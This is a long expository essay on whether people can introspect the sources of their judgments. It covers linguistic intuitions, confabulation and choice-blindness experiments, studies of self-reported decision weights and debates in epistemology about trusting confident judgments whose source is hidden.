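Another of Stich's examples suggests why a speaker's agreement with a rule proves little once a linguist has explained it to her. In experiments by the psychologist Eckhard Hess, men saw two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive in that one but couldn't say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if someone had asked about them. Stich thinks they would then have formed a new belief, not become aware of one they already had. Similarly, a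 speaker who agrees with a rule about "herself" may just have tried it on a few sentences and found that it works.

Stich's example of r assumes that the mind stores the rules one by one, which he doubted. If the rules are instead only built into the way the mind works, as in the calculator, a speaker has even less to find by looking inward, because nothing in her mind states them.

### The voice of competence

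Devitt (2014), in *Linguistic Intuitions and Cognitive Penetrability*, discusses one reason for linguists to trust intuitions whose source the speaker can't identify. He calls it "the voice of competence" and attributes it to Chomsky and his followers. Linguistic competence is whatever enables a person to speak and understand her language. On this view, it also supplies the information in her intuitions. When she judges that "himself" refers to John, that information comes from her language system. She would therefore have privileged access to facts about her language, and her intuitions would be true, apart from slips and distractions.

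Devitt rejects this view. He objects that nobody has explained in any detail how rules built into the language system could produce a judgment about a sentence. If competence did supply these judgments, he asks, why would they contain so little information, and why wouldn't they be in the terms of the grammar? He also cites evidence that children learn to talk in early childhood but can judge sentences only in middle childhood, when their thinking in general has developed.

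Devitt himself thinks that competence gives the speaker data but no information about the data. In his other 2014 paper, *Linguistic Intuitions*, he compares her to an art expert who sees at once that a supposedly ancient statue is a fake, and to a tennis coach who can tell that a serve will be a fault before the ball lands. Years of experience have made them quick to apply a concept to what they see. A speaker who hears "responded the quickly speaker" similarly applies her concept of a good sentence. If she is unsure, she may try to understand the sentence or say it to herself, then judge by how that went. In either case, her judgment comes from the same general-purpose thinking that the expert and the coach use.

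Devitt calls these judgments "theory-laden", but by "theory" he means any background that affects how someone responds to an experience, including habits acquired through training. The term doesn't imply that people consciously theorise about sentences. He accepts that this influence has limits. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer to people who have measured them.

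Devitt's chapter in Barber's book contains a separate argument that matters more for the question of access. He distinguishes the rules that describe a product from those that govern how it is made. A bee that returns from a distant food source dances to show the other bees where the food is. The angle of the dance from the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. Scientists worked out this rule long ago, but they don't know how the bee follows it. In the same way, a grammar might describe English sentences perfectly without describing how anyone produces or understands them. So even a speaker who could recite the rule for "himself" might have no idea how she had just worked out who "himself" referred to.

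### Replies to Devitt

Some of Devitt's critics think he leaves out a stage between hearing a sentence and judging it. According to Mark Textor, a sentence can seem wrong to you before you judge it, and this seeming is itself evidence for linguists. Similarly, one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still seems longer to people who judge the two lines equal. If Textor is right, Devitt's account of judgments doesn't explain why the seemings deserve trust. Devitt denies that this stage exists. He agrees that we automatically hear "himself" as referring to John, but insists that hearing a sentence in a certain way differs from judging that it has a certain property.

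Gareth Fitzgerald defends what he considers the orthodox view, that intuitions result from grammatical competence interacting with the systems we use to perceive and produce speech. Linguists can vary the sentences to try to separate the grammar's contribution from that of the other systems. Devitt replies that Fitzgerald doesn't distinguish access to data from access to information about the data.

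Devitt argued that if theory affects intuitions, linguists should rely on their own intuitions rather than those of ordinary speakers, because linguists have the better theory. Culbertson and Gross tested this conclusion in *Are Linguists Better Subjects?* They asked 42 people to rate 73 sentences from 1 ("perfect") to 4 ("terrible"), and measured how well the ratings agreed within each group.

| Group | People | Average agreement within the group |
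|---|---|---|
| Linguists with PhDs | 7 | 0.48 |
| Students who had taken a course in syntax | 17 | 0.43 |
| Students of other areas of cognitive science | 11 | 0.50 |
| People with no background in cognitive science | 7 | 0.20 |

The professional linguists agreed with one another no better than students who had never studied syntax, and the two groups' ratings also agreed well. The last group did differ, but apparently not because they lacked a theory of grammar. Some of them said they had marked a sentence down because they could think of a better way to put it, or because it contained a word they wouldn't use. They seem to have misunderstood what the experimenters were asking. Two of the groups had only seven people each, and agreement doesn't prove accuracy. But if Devitt were right about linguists, we would expect some sign of it here.

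He had cited earlier studies in his favour. In one, from 1973, ordinary speakers disagreed with linguists' published judgments on many of 150 sentences, and people who had taken a course in generative grammar disagreed less. But Culbertson and Gross point out that the study compared speakers' judgments of each sentence with those of only one linguist, who had written the paper it came from. An anecdote from the 1980s is better evidence that theory sometimes affects intuitions. Two linguists whose theory implied that "Why do you think that he left?" is ambiguous reported that it was, while four others whose theory didn't imply this reported that it wasn't.

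The experiment is stronger evidence against preferring linguists' intuitions than against Devitt's account of where intuitions come from. All the participants had decades of experience with English, and Devitt's broad notion of theory includes the habits that such experience creates. Culbertson and Gross endorse neither Devitt's account nor the voice of competence view.

### How a rule could produce a feeling

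Devitt complained that nobody had explained how competence could produce an intuition. Gross has since offered a tentative answer in *Linguistic Intuitions*, starting from research on how people catch mistakes in speech. Many psychologists think that the mind monitors language as it processes it, and produces an error signal when something goes wrong. On this account, when you hear "She likes chocolate anymore", your language system tries to assign a structure to the words, fails, and issues an error signal. The signal makes the sentence feel bad, and you judge it unacceptable.

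This would explain why people say that a sentence sounds bad before they can say anything else about it, and why some sentences sound worse than others, since error signals can vary in strength. It would also explain why a sentence like "She seems sleeping" can be easy to understand and still sound wrong. Gross presents the idea as a plausible hypothesis and doesn't think it covers every intuition. For example, when you judge that "himself" refers to John, you are doing little more than reporting how you understood the sentence.

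Brøcker has suggested that intuitions in general are reports of what it is like to try to comprehend a sentence. Competence at least partly causes that experience, so the reports are evidence about competence, but the speaker doesn't need any special message from her language system. This is close to what Devitt says about difficult sentences, but Devitt puts more weight on the judgment and the concepts involved in it.

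Gross's account could also answer Devitt's question about why competence gives speakers so little information. The error signal might carry detailed information about what went wrong, most of which might never reach the speaker's judgment. People can see far more shades of colour than they have concepts for, and they could likewise detect more kinds of grammatical fault than they have concepts for. It would also be unsurprising if children could talk before they could judge sentences, because a child who hears that something is wrong may not yet have the concepts to say so.

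### Three claims about competence

The phrase "the voice of competence" conflates claims that are easier to assess separately. One is that competence helps cause the intuition. Another is that it supplies the intuition's content, so the judgment repeats a result the language system has already produced. A third would be that the speaker can inspect her competence and see which rules led to the judgment.

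| View | Competence helps to cause the intuition | Competence supplies its content | The speaker can inspect the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of competence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Devitt | Yes | No | No |
| Gross | Yes | Perhaps, for some intuitions | Generally not |
| Brøcker | Yes, in part | Not necessarily | Not claimed |

Fitzgerald is committed to the first claim, and Textor uses seemings to try to save something like the second. Even the voice of competence view doesn't include the third. On Devitt's reading, Chomsky holds that speakers have privileged access to particular facts, such as the fact that "himself" refers to John. The principles from which those facts follow remain unconscious.

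Gross comes closest to the third claim when he considers whether a speaker might sometimes feel that a problem with a sentence is grammatical rather than one of meaning or pronunciation. A trained linguist might even feel that the sentence breaks a particular rule. Gross calls this speculative and warns that such feelings may just be theoretical hunches. In general, he thinks a speaker's competence can produce an intuition without her knowing that competence is its source.

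People often have some idea of where a sentence goes wrong. Someone who rejects "They want to be teacher" will probably point to "teacher" and suggest "teachers". She may have access to the cue behind her judgment, but she may instead have tried alternatives until one sounded right. In that case, she located the problem through a second intuition rather than by tracing the cause of the first.

In Dienes and Scott's terms, the speaker has conscious judgment knowledge but unconscious structural knowledge. Pietroski similarly writes that a speaker may be able to tell that she can't hear a string of words as having a certain meaning, but have no idea what is stopping her. Often she can't tell whether the obstacle has anything to do with grammar.

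### When the feeling and the grammar disagree

This is why linguists distinguish acceptability from grammaticality. A sentence is acceptable if it sounds natural and is easy to understand, and grammatical if the rules of the language allow it. Speakers report whether a sentence is acceptable, and linguists then argue about whether it is grammatical. Devitt thinks that linguists make too much of the distinction, and that acceptability judgments are evidence only so far as they reflect grammaticality. But speakers can accept ungrammatical sentences and reject grammatical ones.

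"The rat ate the cheese" is obviously a good sentence. We can say which rat we mean by adding "the cat chased", which gives "The rat the cat chased ate the cheese". If we then say which cat we mean in the same way, we get:

"The rat the cat the dog chased chased ate the cheese."

Most people find this sentence dreadful. Yet we built it by using the same construction twice, and it has a clear meaning: the dog chased the cat, the cat chased the rat, and the rat ate the cheese. Linguists usually conclude that the sentence is grammatical, and that it sounds bad because people can't keep track of three unfinished clauses at once. They draw this conclusion from theory. Someone could instead propose a grammar that forbids using the construction twice. Introspection doesn't settle which account is right, because the sentence would just sound wrong whether it overloaded memory or broke a rule.

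People can even be mistaken about whether a sentence is acceptable to them. Many reject "The horse walked past the barn fell" because they take "walked" as the main verb and then can't fit "fell" into the sentence. After reading "The horse that was walked past the barn fell", they may see how to understand the shorter sentence and accept it, even though their grammar hasn't changed.

Conversely, "More people have been to France than I have" sounds fine to most people at first but has no coherent meaning. It seems to compare the number of people who have been to France with another number, but "than I have" doesn't provide one. The sentence resembles two that do make sense, "More people have been to France than to Spain" and "You have been to France more often than I have". Devitt says that speakers discover the problem as soon as they deliberately try to understand the sentence.

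He takes the example to show that immediate intuitions are perceptual judgments, which can be wrong. Gross can explain it too, since the language system may produce no error signal, or may produce one that somehow doesn't affect the judgment. So the illusion doesn't show which of them is right about where intuitions come from. It does count against the idea that a sentence feels acceptable because it has been checked against the rules and passed. The feeling seems to depend on how smoothly the sentence is processed, much as the feeling of knowing depends on what a search of memory brings up. Smooth processing is normally a good sign that a sentence is grammatical, because sentences that break the rules are usually harder to process.

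### How well do the judgments hold up?

Linguists choose examples like these because they are unusual, so the examples tell us little about how reliable intuitions are in general. For decades, critics worried that linguists were building theories on their own verdicts and those of a few colleagues. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) checked many of these verdicts. They randomly selected 150 English sentences marked as bad or doubtful in articles published in *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010. They paired each one with a similar sentence that was supposed to be better, and wrote eight versions of every sentence so that the results wouldn't depend on particular words.

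They then tested the pairs on 936 people with no training in linguistics. Some rated the sentences on a seven-point scale, some rated them by magnitude estimation, and others saw both sentences of a pair and chose the better one. One pair turned out to be a duplicate, which left 149. In the choice task, people clearly preferred the same sentence as the linguists in 141 pairs and the other sentence in four. The results for the remaining four were inconclusive.

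This gives an agreement rate of about 95 per cent, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points. Other combinations of task and statistical test gave rates from 85 to 99 per cent. Sprouse and colleagues prefer the figure from the choice task because that task is the most sensitive of the three and the most similar to what linguists do. A 2016 replication by Mahowald and colleagues also succeeded, according to FORRT's entry on the study, though they found that the differences between sentences ranged from very large to nonexistent.

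These results make it hard to argue that linguists' theories routinely distort their verdicts, since hundreds of people who had never heard of the theories gave the same verdicts. But the sample included only judgments of how good a sentence sounds, which make up about half of the English judgments in the journal. Sprouse and colleagues didn't test judgments about who "himself" or "her" refers to, which make up another 15 per cent. There is some reason to expect less agreement on these. In a 1997 study, Gordon and Hendrick found that ordinary speakers didn't accept "Her brother visited Sally at college" with "her" referring to Sally, although several linguists had said that such sentences allow this. Much of this difference disappeared when the researchers took account of the other sentences people had been reading.

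Agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts are right about the grammar. Sprouse and colleagues themselves note that the same outside influence could mislead both linguists and ordinary speakers. If they had paired the sentence about the rat with "The dog chased the cat that chased the rat that ate the cheese", nearly everyone, linguists included, would presumably have preferred the second sentence. That agreement wouldn't have shown whether the first sentence breaks a rule or just overloads memory.

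Linguists are perhaps the best evidence that people can have reliable intuitions about sentences without having access to what produces them. They are fluent speakers who know the technical vocabulary and have spent years attending closely to how sentences strike them. Yet they have long disagreed about whether judgments about words like "herself" and "her" come from rules of grammar or from expectations about how people normally make themselves understood. They try to settle the question by comparing more sentences and testing more speakers, which they would have little need to do if they could observe the source of their own intuitions.

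## Can people report how they reached a judgment?

People may have little to say about why a sentence sounds wrong to them, but they will probably answer at once if you ask why they took their job or why they like a neighbour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out a similar contrast with memory in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Someone who has just recalled her mother's maiden name usually can't say how she did it, though she can readily explain her opinions of other people.

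Nisbett and Wilson thought that people are aware of the results of their thinking but cannot observe how they reached them. On their view, people explain their judgments by applying general ideas about what causes what. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that none of his worst enemies had come.

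### Four identical pairs of stockings

In a mock consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

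Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered, but they suggested that shoppers habitually look at everything before deciding, which favours whatever they see last. If so, the denials are less absurd than they seem. A woman who examines the pairs from left to right might find the last one slightly finer. She would be right that she chose it because it seemed finer, but she couldn't tell that its position made it seem so. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may also have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

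People also blame things that had no effect. Students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside rated the film no lower than students who watched without the noise. Yet 55 per cent of those who heard the saw said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Unlike the stockings' position on the table, the noise was a plausible reason for the judgment.

If people explain their judgments with general theories, an outsider who knows the same theories should explain those judgments just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant in four ways, then said how each fact had influenced each judgment.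 The researchers calculated each fact's actual average effect by comparing readers of different versions. Observers who never saw the file also estimated the effects from brief descriptions of the facts.

| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | .94 | .99 |
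| How much the reader likes her | −.31 | .89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | .14 | .84 |
| How flexible she would be | .11 | .77 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose estimates correlated .98 with the true effects. Neither group knew what had affected the other judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Koriat's students failed a similar test, because they predicted their own recognition no more accurately than he did from the letters they had reported.

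This standard seems right, but the experiment applies it weakly. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so a figure of .11 is compatible with almost any true value. The averages also hide differences between individuals. Suppose that spilling coffee made half of the women like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and that all of them reported this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be about zero, and the researchers could not tell how much the women knew. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the women did have some access to what had influenced them.

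### Defending the wrong face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. Three times per person, he used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

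People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) straight away, and no more than 26 per cent including those they mentioned later. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Most people explained a choice they hadn't made, and some of them praised features that only the wrong face had. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons a confabulation. A few people instead gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as saying they chose a solemn woman because she smiled.

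Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found the two kinds equally detailed, emotional and certain. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation of this result, that people might be confabulating even when nobody has tricked them. The experiment doesn't establish this, because in both cases people had a face in front of them and could say what was attractive about it, so similar explanations aren't surprising. A woman who says "I like her eyes" about a face she rejected may even be right about what she generally likes in a face.

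Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness, and Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. But people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, researchers switched the people whom participants had identified. Participants detected 19 per cent of the switches at once but 61 per cent at some point.

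Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for such silent detections. On a computer, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs, and on eight of the 30 trials they then saw the one they had rejected. They objected to 56 per cent of these swaps. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. The participants identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Nine of the ten people who had never objected said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, so they may have knowingly made up reasons to play along, which isn't confabulation.

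The results were less clear with faces. A second group of 23 people objected to 60 per cent of the swaps, but later identified only 29 per cent of those they hadn't objected to. Perhaps they had missed the others, or had noticed them and then forgotten which unfamiliar faces were involved. Their pupils widened at swapped faces, including those they neither mentioned nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people were surprised and knew something was wrong. But F.E.'s skin responded to relatives he didn't recognise, so a bodily response doesn't show that someone is aware of what caused it.

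Silence probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Vogel (2024) reports in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* that people miss some swaps even when told to look for them. He also found that confabulating about a choice involves brain regions that people use to understand others. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view, though a brain region can serve more than one purpose.

In *A first person access*, an expert guided some people through describing how they had chosen a face, and these people detected 80 per cent of the swaps. The researchers concluded that people can access their decision processes with the right help. A simpler explanation is that describing a choice in detail helps you remember which face you chose. You can then detect a swap without knowing why you preferred that face.

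### What passes through attention

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon were more optimistic about such reports. They held that people can accurately report the thoughts that pass through their attention if they do so at the time or very soon afterwards. A woman multiplying 24 by 36 aloud may say "six fours are 24, carry the two". This is good evidence of how she is doing the sum, and could also explain a mistake in her answer. But she can't say how her memory produced 24 from six and four, because that process didn't pass through her attention. Likewise, a shopper who paid attention to the stockings and not to their order couldn't report how the order affected the choice.

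Nisbett and Wilson would say that she is reporting intermediate results, not the process. An acquaintance of theirs insisted that he knew exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They replied that he still couldn't say how he had recalled his uncle's surname.

They are right about that, but he did know something about how he reached the answer, and an observer could hardly have guessed it. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the word "process", which can mean a series of steps or whatever leads from one step to the next. People can often report some of the steps, but usually not what leads from one to the next. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their studies don't show that people could never report a process accurately. To show that, they say, an experimenter would have to try such things as interrupting people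 mid-judgment or telling them beforehand to attend to their own thinking.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) argue that many claims of unconscious influence rest on weak tests of awareness. As in the work on artificial grammars, people may seem unaware because the experimenter asked too late or about the wrong thing.

In a gambling game with four decks of cards, two of the decks offer bigger wins but lose money in the long run. In 1997, Bechara and colleagues asked players broad questions about what was going on in the game, and reported that players began to favour the good decks before they could explain which ones were good. In 2004, Maia and McClelland asked detailed questions about each deck, and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better.

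Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcome the call for better methods but think that general scepticism about unconscious processes is unwarranted. Rejecting a claim of unconscious influence also does not by itself show that people have access to their reasons. The players who knew which decks were better had a good reason for their choices, but they may not have been able to tell that this knowledge had guided them. To find out, we need to measure what guided them without relying on what they say.

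### Working out what someone cares about from 100 choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured how well individuals could report how they made their choices. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. They then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. In another version, people chose between films and later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

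To estimate how heavily someone weighted each attribute, the researchers assumed that she adds up the good and bad points of each home. If x₁ to x₉ are a home's scores on the nine attributes, and w₁ to w₉ are the weights she gives them, then

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₉x₉.

She doesn't always choose the home with the higher value, but she is more likely to when the difference is large:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

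The number β is higher for people who choose more consistently.

Suppose that only size and kitchen matter. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 0.9. A woman who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20 values A at 0.66 and B at 0.48. If β is 5, she has a 71 per cent chance of choosing A. If the two weights were swapped, the chance would be only 14 per cent. So choosing A is some evidence that she cares more about size. One choice proves little, but a computer can search for the weights that best explain all 100 choices.

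Many people choose in simpler ways. Some decide by a single attribute, some give equal weight to everything they consider, and some notice only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Including the full method and combinations of these shortcuts, there were six possible methods. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and found that only 40 per cent of people used the full method. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which may have made people seem less aware than they were.

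The researchers scored each person's report by correlating her nine reported weights with the nine estimated from her choices. The average correlation was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 for films. Some people had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still .75, .82 and .52. A correlation does not depend on the overall size of the weights, so someone who reported every weight as half its estimated size would still score 1. But the sizes were also fairly accurate, with reported and estimated weights differing by an average of about 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

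People were less accurate in reporting their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the method that best fitted their choices, compared with the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed each observer all 100 choices that one person had made, and paid the observers, but not the choosers, for accuracy. Binder and colleagues applied much the same standard to language models in a 2024 study that *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes.

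| Average correlation with the estimated weights | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| People who made the choices | .80 | .57 |
| Observers who saw the choices | .63 | .32 |

The observers did quite well, so people could learn a good deal about their own weights just by watching what they choose. But the choosers did better, and were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to report the right method. This would have surprised many experts. When the researchers described the housing task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of .44 for the choosers. Only three predicted .80, and none predicted more.

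The choosers could have had private information without observing how they chose. For example, a woman might know from experience that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films gave no more accurate reports, and observers of similar age and background to the chooser did no better than other observers. To settle the matter, they suggest influencing people's choices in unexpected ways, such as with subtle visual cues, and testing whether people can report the change.

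The task also favoured accurate reports. The table named every attribute, and the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A participant may have decided early on to choose mainly by size and later remembered that decision. That would be real access to part of the process, of the kind Ericsson and Simon described. It wouldn't show that she could report an influence she never considered, such as a home's position on the screen.

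Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested influences that people are less likely to consider by giving 727 people tasks that induce 11 well-known biases. One was anchoring, in which a number you have just seen pulls your estimate towards it. Nisbett and Wilson had expected people to be especially blind to many such effects. The correlation between how much people thought each bias had influenced them and how much it really had was between .3 and .45. So people had some awareness of the biases, but even at .45 their reports accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how much the biases affected them.

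People therefore seem able to report what they considered, roughly how much it mattered, and sometimes the rule they used. They do this best when the influences are visible, they are paying attention to how they choose, and someone asks soon afterwards about particular influences. They are much worse at reporting what made an option seem attractive. Morris and colleagues also doubt that anyone could report finer details, such as how the mind accumulates evidence for each option until it settles on one.

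### Being sure of one's reasons

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people feel certain of an explanation when there are few possible causes, and when the one they pick is noticeable and plausible and has occurred with the same result before. All of this can be true even if that cause had no effect this time. They predicted that people would often be more certain of a plausible cause that had no effect than of an implausible one that had a large effect.

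The evidence since then is mostly indirect. In Johansson and colleagues' experiment, people sounded as certain when they explained a choice they hadn't made as when they explained one they had. Morris and colleagues gave people questionnaires about how much they reflect on themselves and how well they understand their own thoughts. The answers didn't predict how accurately people reported the weights or the method they had used. But neither team asked people how sure they were of each explanation and compared this with how accurate it was.

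Being confident in a choice is different from being confident in the reasons for it. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to object to a swap when they had been more confident of their original choice. This suggests that confidence is related to how firmly a person holds a preference, but it doesn't show that she knows where the preference came from.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right about what makes people certain, confidence in an explanation should work much like the feeling of knowing. It should be a good guide only where the plausible causes are usually the real ones. A stockbroker who is sure that she rejected a share because of its weak earnings is probably right, because her training taught her to give weight to earnings. But she might be just as sure of that if she had rejected the share because it came first on her list.

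## Should a confident judgment be trusted when its source is hidden?

Whether a person is entitled to rely on a judgment is a separate question from whether she can inspect the process behind it. A woman who sees her sister across a crowded station can reasonably trust that it is her sister, even though she can't explain how she recognised her. When she does long division, she can follow every step and may still get the wrong answer.

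### A clairvoyant and a familiar face

Philosophers divide broadly into internalists and externalists about what makes a belief justified, or reasonable to hold. Internalists think justification depends entirely on what is in the believer's mind. Laurence BonJour defends a demanding version of internalism, which requires the believer to be aware of something that makes the belief likely to be true. Externalists think facts outside the believer's mind can matter too. According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the best-known externalist view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer knows nothing about that process.

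*Spectrum Epistemology* discusses a case that BonJour used to object to reliabilism. An imaginary man called Norman is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against having this power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to hold this belief, because as far as Norman can tell, it is no better than a hunch.

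Many people agree with BonJour about Norman. But if Norman's fault is that he can't tell where his belief came from, the woman in the station seems to share it. An internalist can reply that she has recognised her sister thousands of times and has nearly always turned out to be right. That record gives her a reason to trust her recognition even though she doesn't know how it works, and Norman has no such record.

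That is a good reply, but it has problems. A two-year-old who recognises his mother has presumably never thought about his record. And if the woman needs a reason to trust her eyes, she seems to need another to trust her memory of those earlier meetings, and so on endlessly. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility require. Wallis objects in *Internalism and Irrationality* that BonJour wrongly assumes we can easily separate a person's point of view from her psychological processes.

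Reliabilists can easily account for the sister's case, but Norman's is harder for them. Goldman shares the intuition that people like Norman lack knowledge. He suggests that we judge a way of forming beliefs by comparing it with familiar good and bad ones, and clairvoyance doesn't resemble any of the good ones. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, finds this explanation incomplete, because we might just have no opinion about a method that doesn't match.

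Nagel's own explanation starts from BonJour's later version of the story, in which beliefs occur to a clairvoyant called Amanda out of nowhere and she accepts them without ever having checked one. When an odd thought comes to mind, people normally stop and ask where it came from. At this point Amanda has nothing to go on but accepts the thought anyway, which is generally a bad way to form beliefs. Nagel concludes that we naturally see her as unreliable, although her clairvoyance is accurate. When we recognise a friend, we usually don't stop to ask where the recognition came from.

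An internalist could change the story so that Amanda blindly accepts only the thoughts that her clairvoyance produces. Whether she is reliable then depends on how we describe her method, which is poor if described as "accepting odd thoughts without evidence" but excellent if described as "accepting clairvoyant thoughts". Real judgments raise the same difficulty. "Recognising faces" covers both a woman who spots her sister and a witness who picks out a stranger she once saw for ten seconds at night.

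Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, which he sets out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, is the least demanding view. On this view, if something seems true to a person, that alone gives her some justification for believing it, as long as she has no reason for doubt. A reason for doubt may be evidence that the belief is false, or evidence that the seeming is unreliable, as when she learns that a red light is shining on an object that looks red. Philosophers call the second kind an undercutting defeater.

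On this view Norman also has some justification, if it really seems to him that the President is in New York. Huemer accepts a similar result for a man whose brain malfunction gives him the impression, when he looks at a walnut tree, that someone planted it on 24 April 1914. But Huemer points out that any normal adult would have a reason to doubt the impression, because people can't tell when a tree was planted by looking at it.

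| View | What makes it reasonable to rely on a judgment | Norman | The woman in the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonJour's internalism | Being aware of a reason to think it is probably true | Not justified | Justified, if she is aware of her past success |
| Reliabilism | A process that usually gets things right | Justified, unless blind acceptance makes the whole process unreliable | Justified |
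| Phenomenal conservatism | It seems true, and there is no reason for doubt | Justified to some degree | Justified |

Huemer's view is harder to defend when the hidden source of a judgment is bad. In an example from the philosopher Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and without her knowing it, this belief makes his face look angry to her. Phenomenal conservatism implies that his angry look now gives her some justification for the belief that caused it. It also implies that people who thought Sebastian Weisdorf was famous, because they had forgotten reading his name, had some justification for thinking so. Defenders of the view reply that Jill's belief is rational even if she is not, or that she is justified but still to blame. Either reply may be right, but Jill still wouldn't know how much to rely on how Jack's face looks to her.

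None of these views requires a person to observe the process behind her judgment. They disagree mainly about someone who has neither a track record nor any reason for doubt, and few people stay in that position for long. Norman, for example, could begin to build a track record by checking his belief against a newspaper.

### Does confidence show that a judgment is right?

The judgment that Norman doesn't know the President's location also has a hidden source. Philosophers often test theories of knowledge against such reactions to short stories. In one, Wanda glances at a station clock that shows 4.15. The clock stopped two days ago, but it happens to be 4.15. Most philosophers feel sure that Wanda doesn't know the time, although her belief is true and she has good reason for it. Stories with this structure are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963.

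Nagel (2011), in *Intuitions and Experiments*, defends the use of these intuitions while accepting that their workings are "not exposed to us at the moment of judgment". She also accepts that a strong intuition may be wrong, and uses Koriat's research on confidence to explain why.

In 1975, Koriat asked English speakers to match pairs of opposites in Thai, Kannada and Yoruba with their translations. One task, for example, was to guess which of "tuun" and "luk" meant "deep" and which meant "shallow". People got 53 per cent right when they rated their answer a wild guess and 66 per cent when they were most confident, so they seemed to have some sense of when they were right. A year later he separated the pairs that most people matched correctly from those that most people got wrong. From low to high confidence, accuracy rose from 70 to 80 per cent for the first group of pairs but fell from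 34 to 24 per cent for the second. People were more confident when they chose the popular answer, much as they were with the deceptive general-knowledge questions.

Koriat's explanation is that a person faced with two options draws a small sample from the considerations she has in memory. She gives the answer that most of them favour, and is more confident the more lopsided the sample is. Suppose that three quarters of the considerations favour answer A and she draws seven. The chance that at least six of them favour A is

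7 × 0.75⁶ × 0.25 + 0.75⁷ ≈ 0.445.

The chance that at least six favour B is about 0.001. So if she feels very sure, she would probably give the same answer tomorrow, and so would other people with similar considerations in memory. Whether the answer is right depends on whether those considerations point towards the truth.

Perception works much the same way. In one of Koriat's experiments, about 85 per cent of people picked the shorter of two squiggly lines as the longer. Nagel points out that such illusions don't make us stop trusting our eyes, which are usually right. She thinks intuitions about knowledge deserve similar trust because they come from mindreading, the everyday ability to work out what other people think and know. We use it constantly to predict what people will do, and we can learn from predictions that fail.

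In 2001, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich had reported that 74 per cent of Western students denied knowledge in a Gettier case, compared with 43 per cent of East Asian and 39 per cent of South Asian students. If intuitions about knowledge depend on where one's family comes from, they seem a poor guide to what knowledge is. Nagel and two colleagues therefore gave 222 students several kinds of story:

| Wanda looks at the clock, and ... | Said that the person in such a story knows (%) |
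|---|---|
| it is working | 72.0 |
| it is working, but she couldn't have told if it had stopped | 39.8 |
| it has stopped, but happens to show the right time | 32.9 |
| it has stopped, and shows the wrong time | 15.8 |

The answers had no significant correlation with ethnicity or gender.

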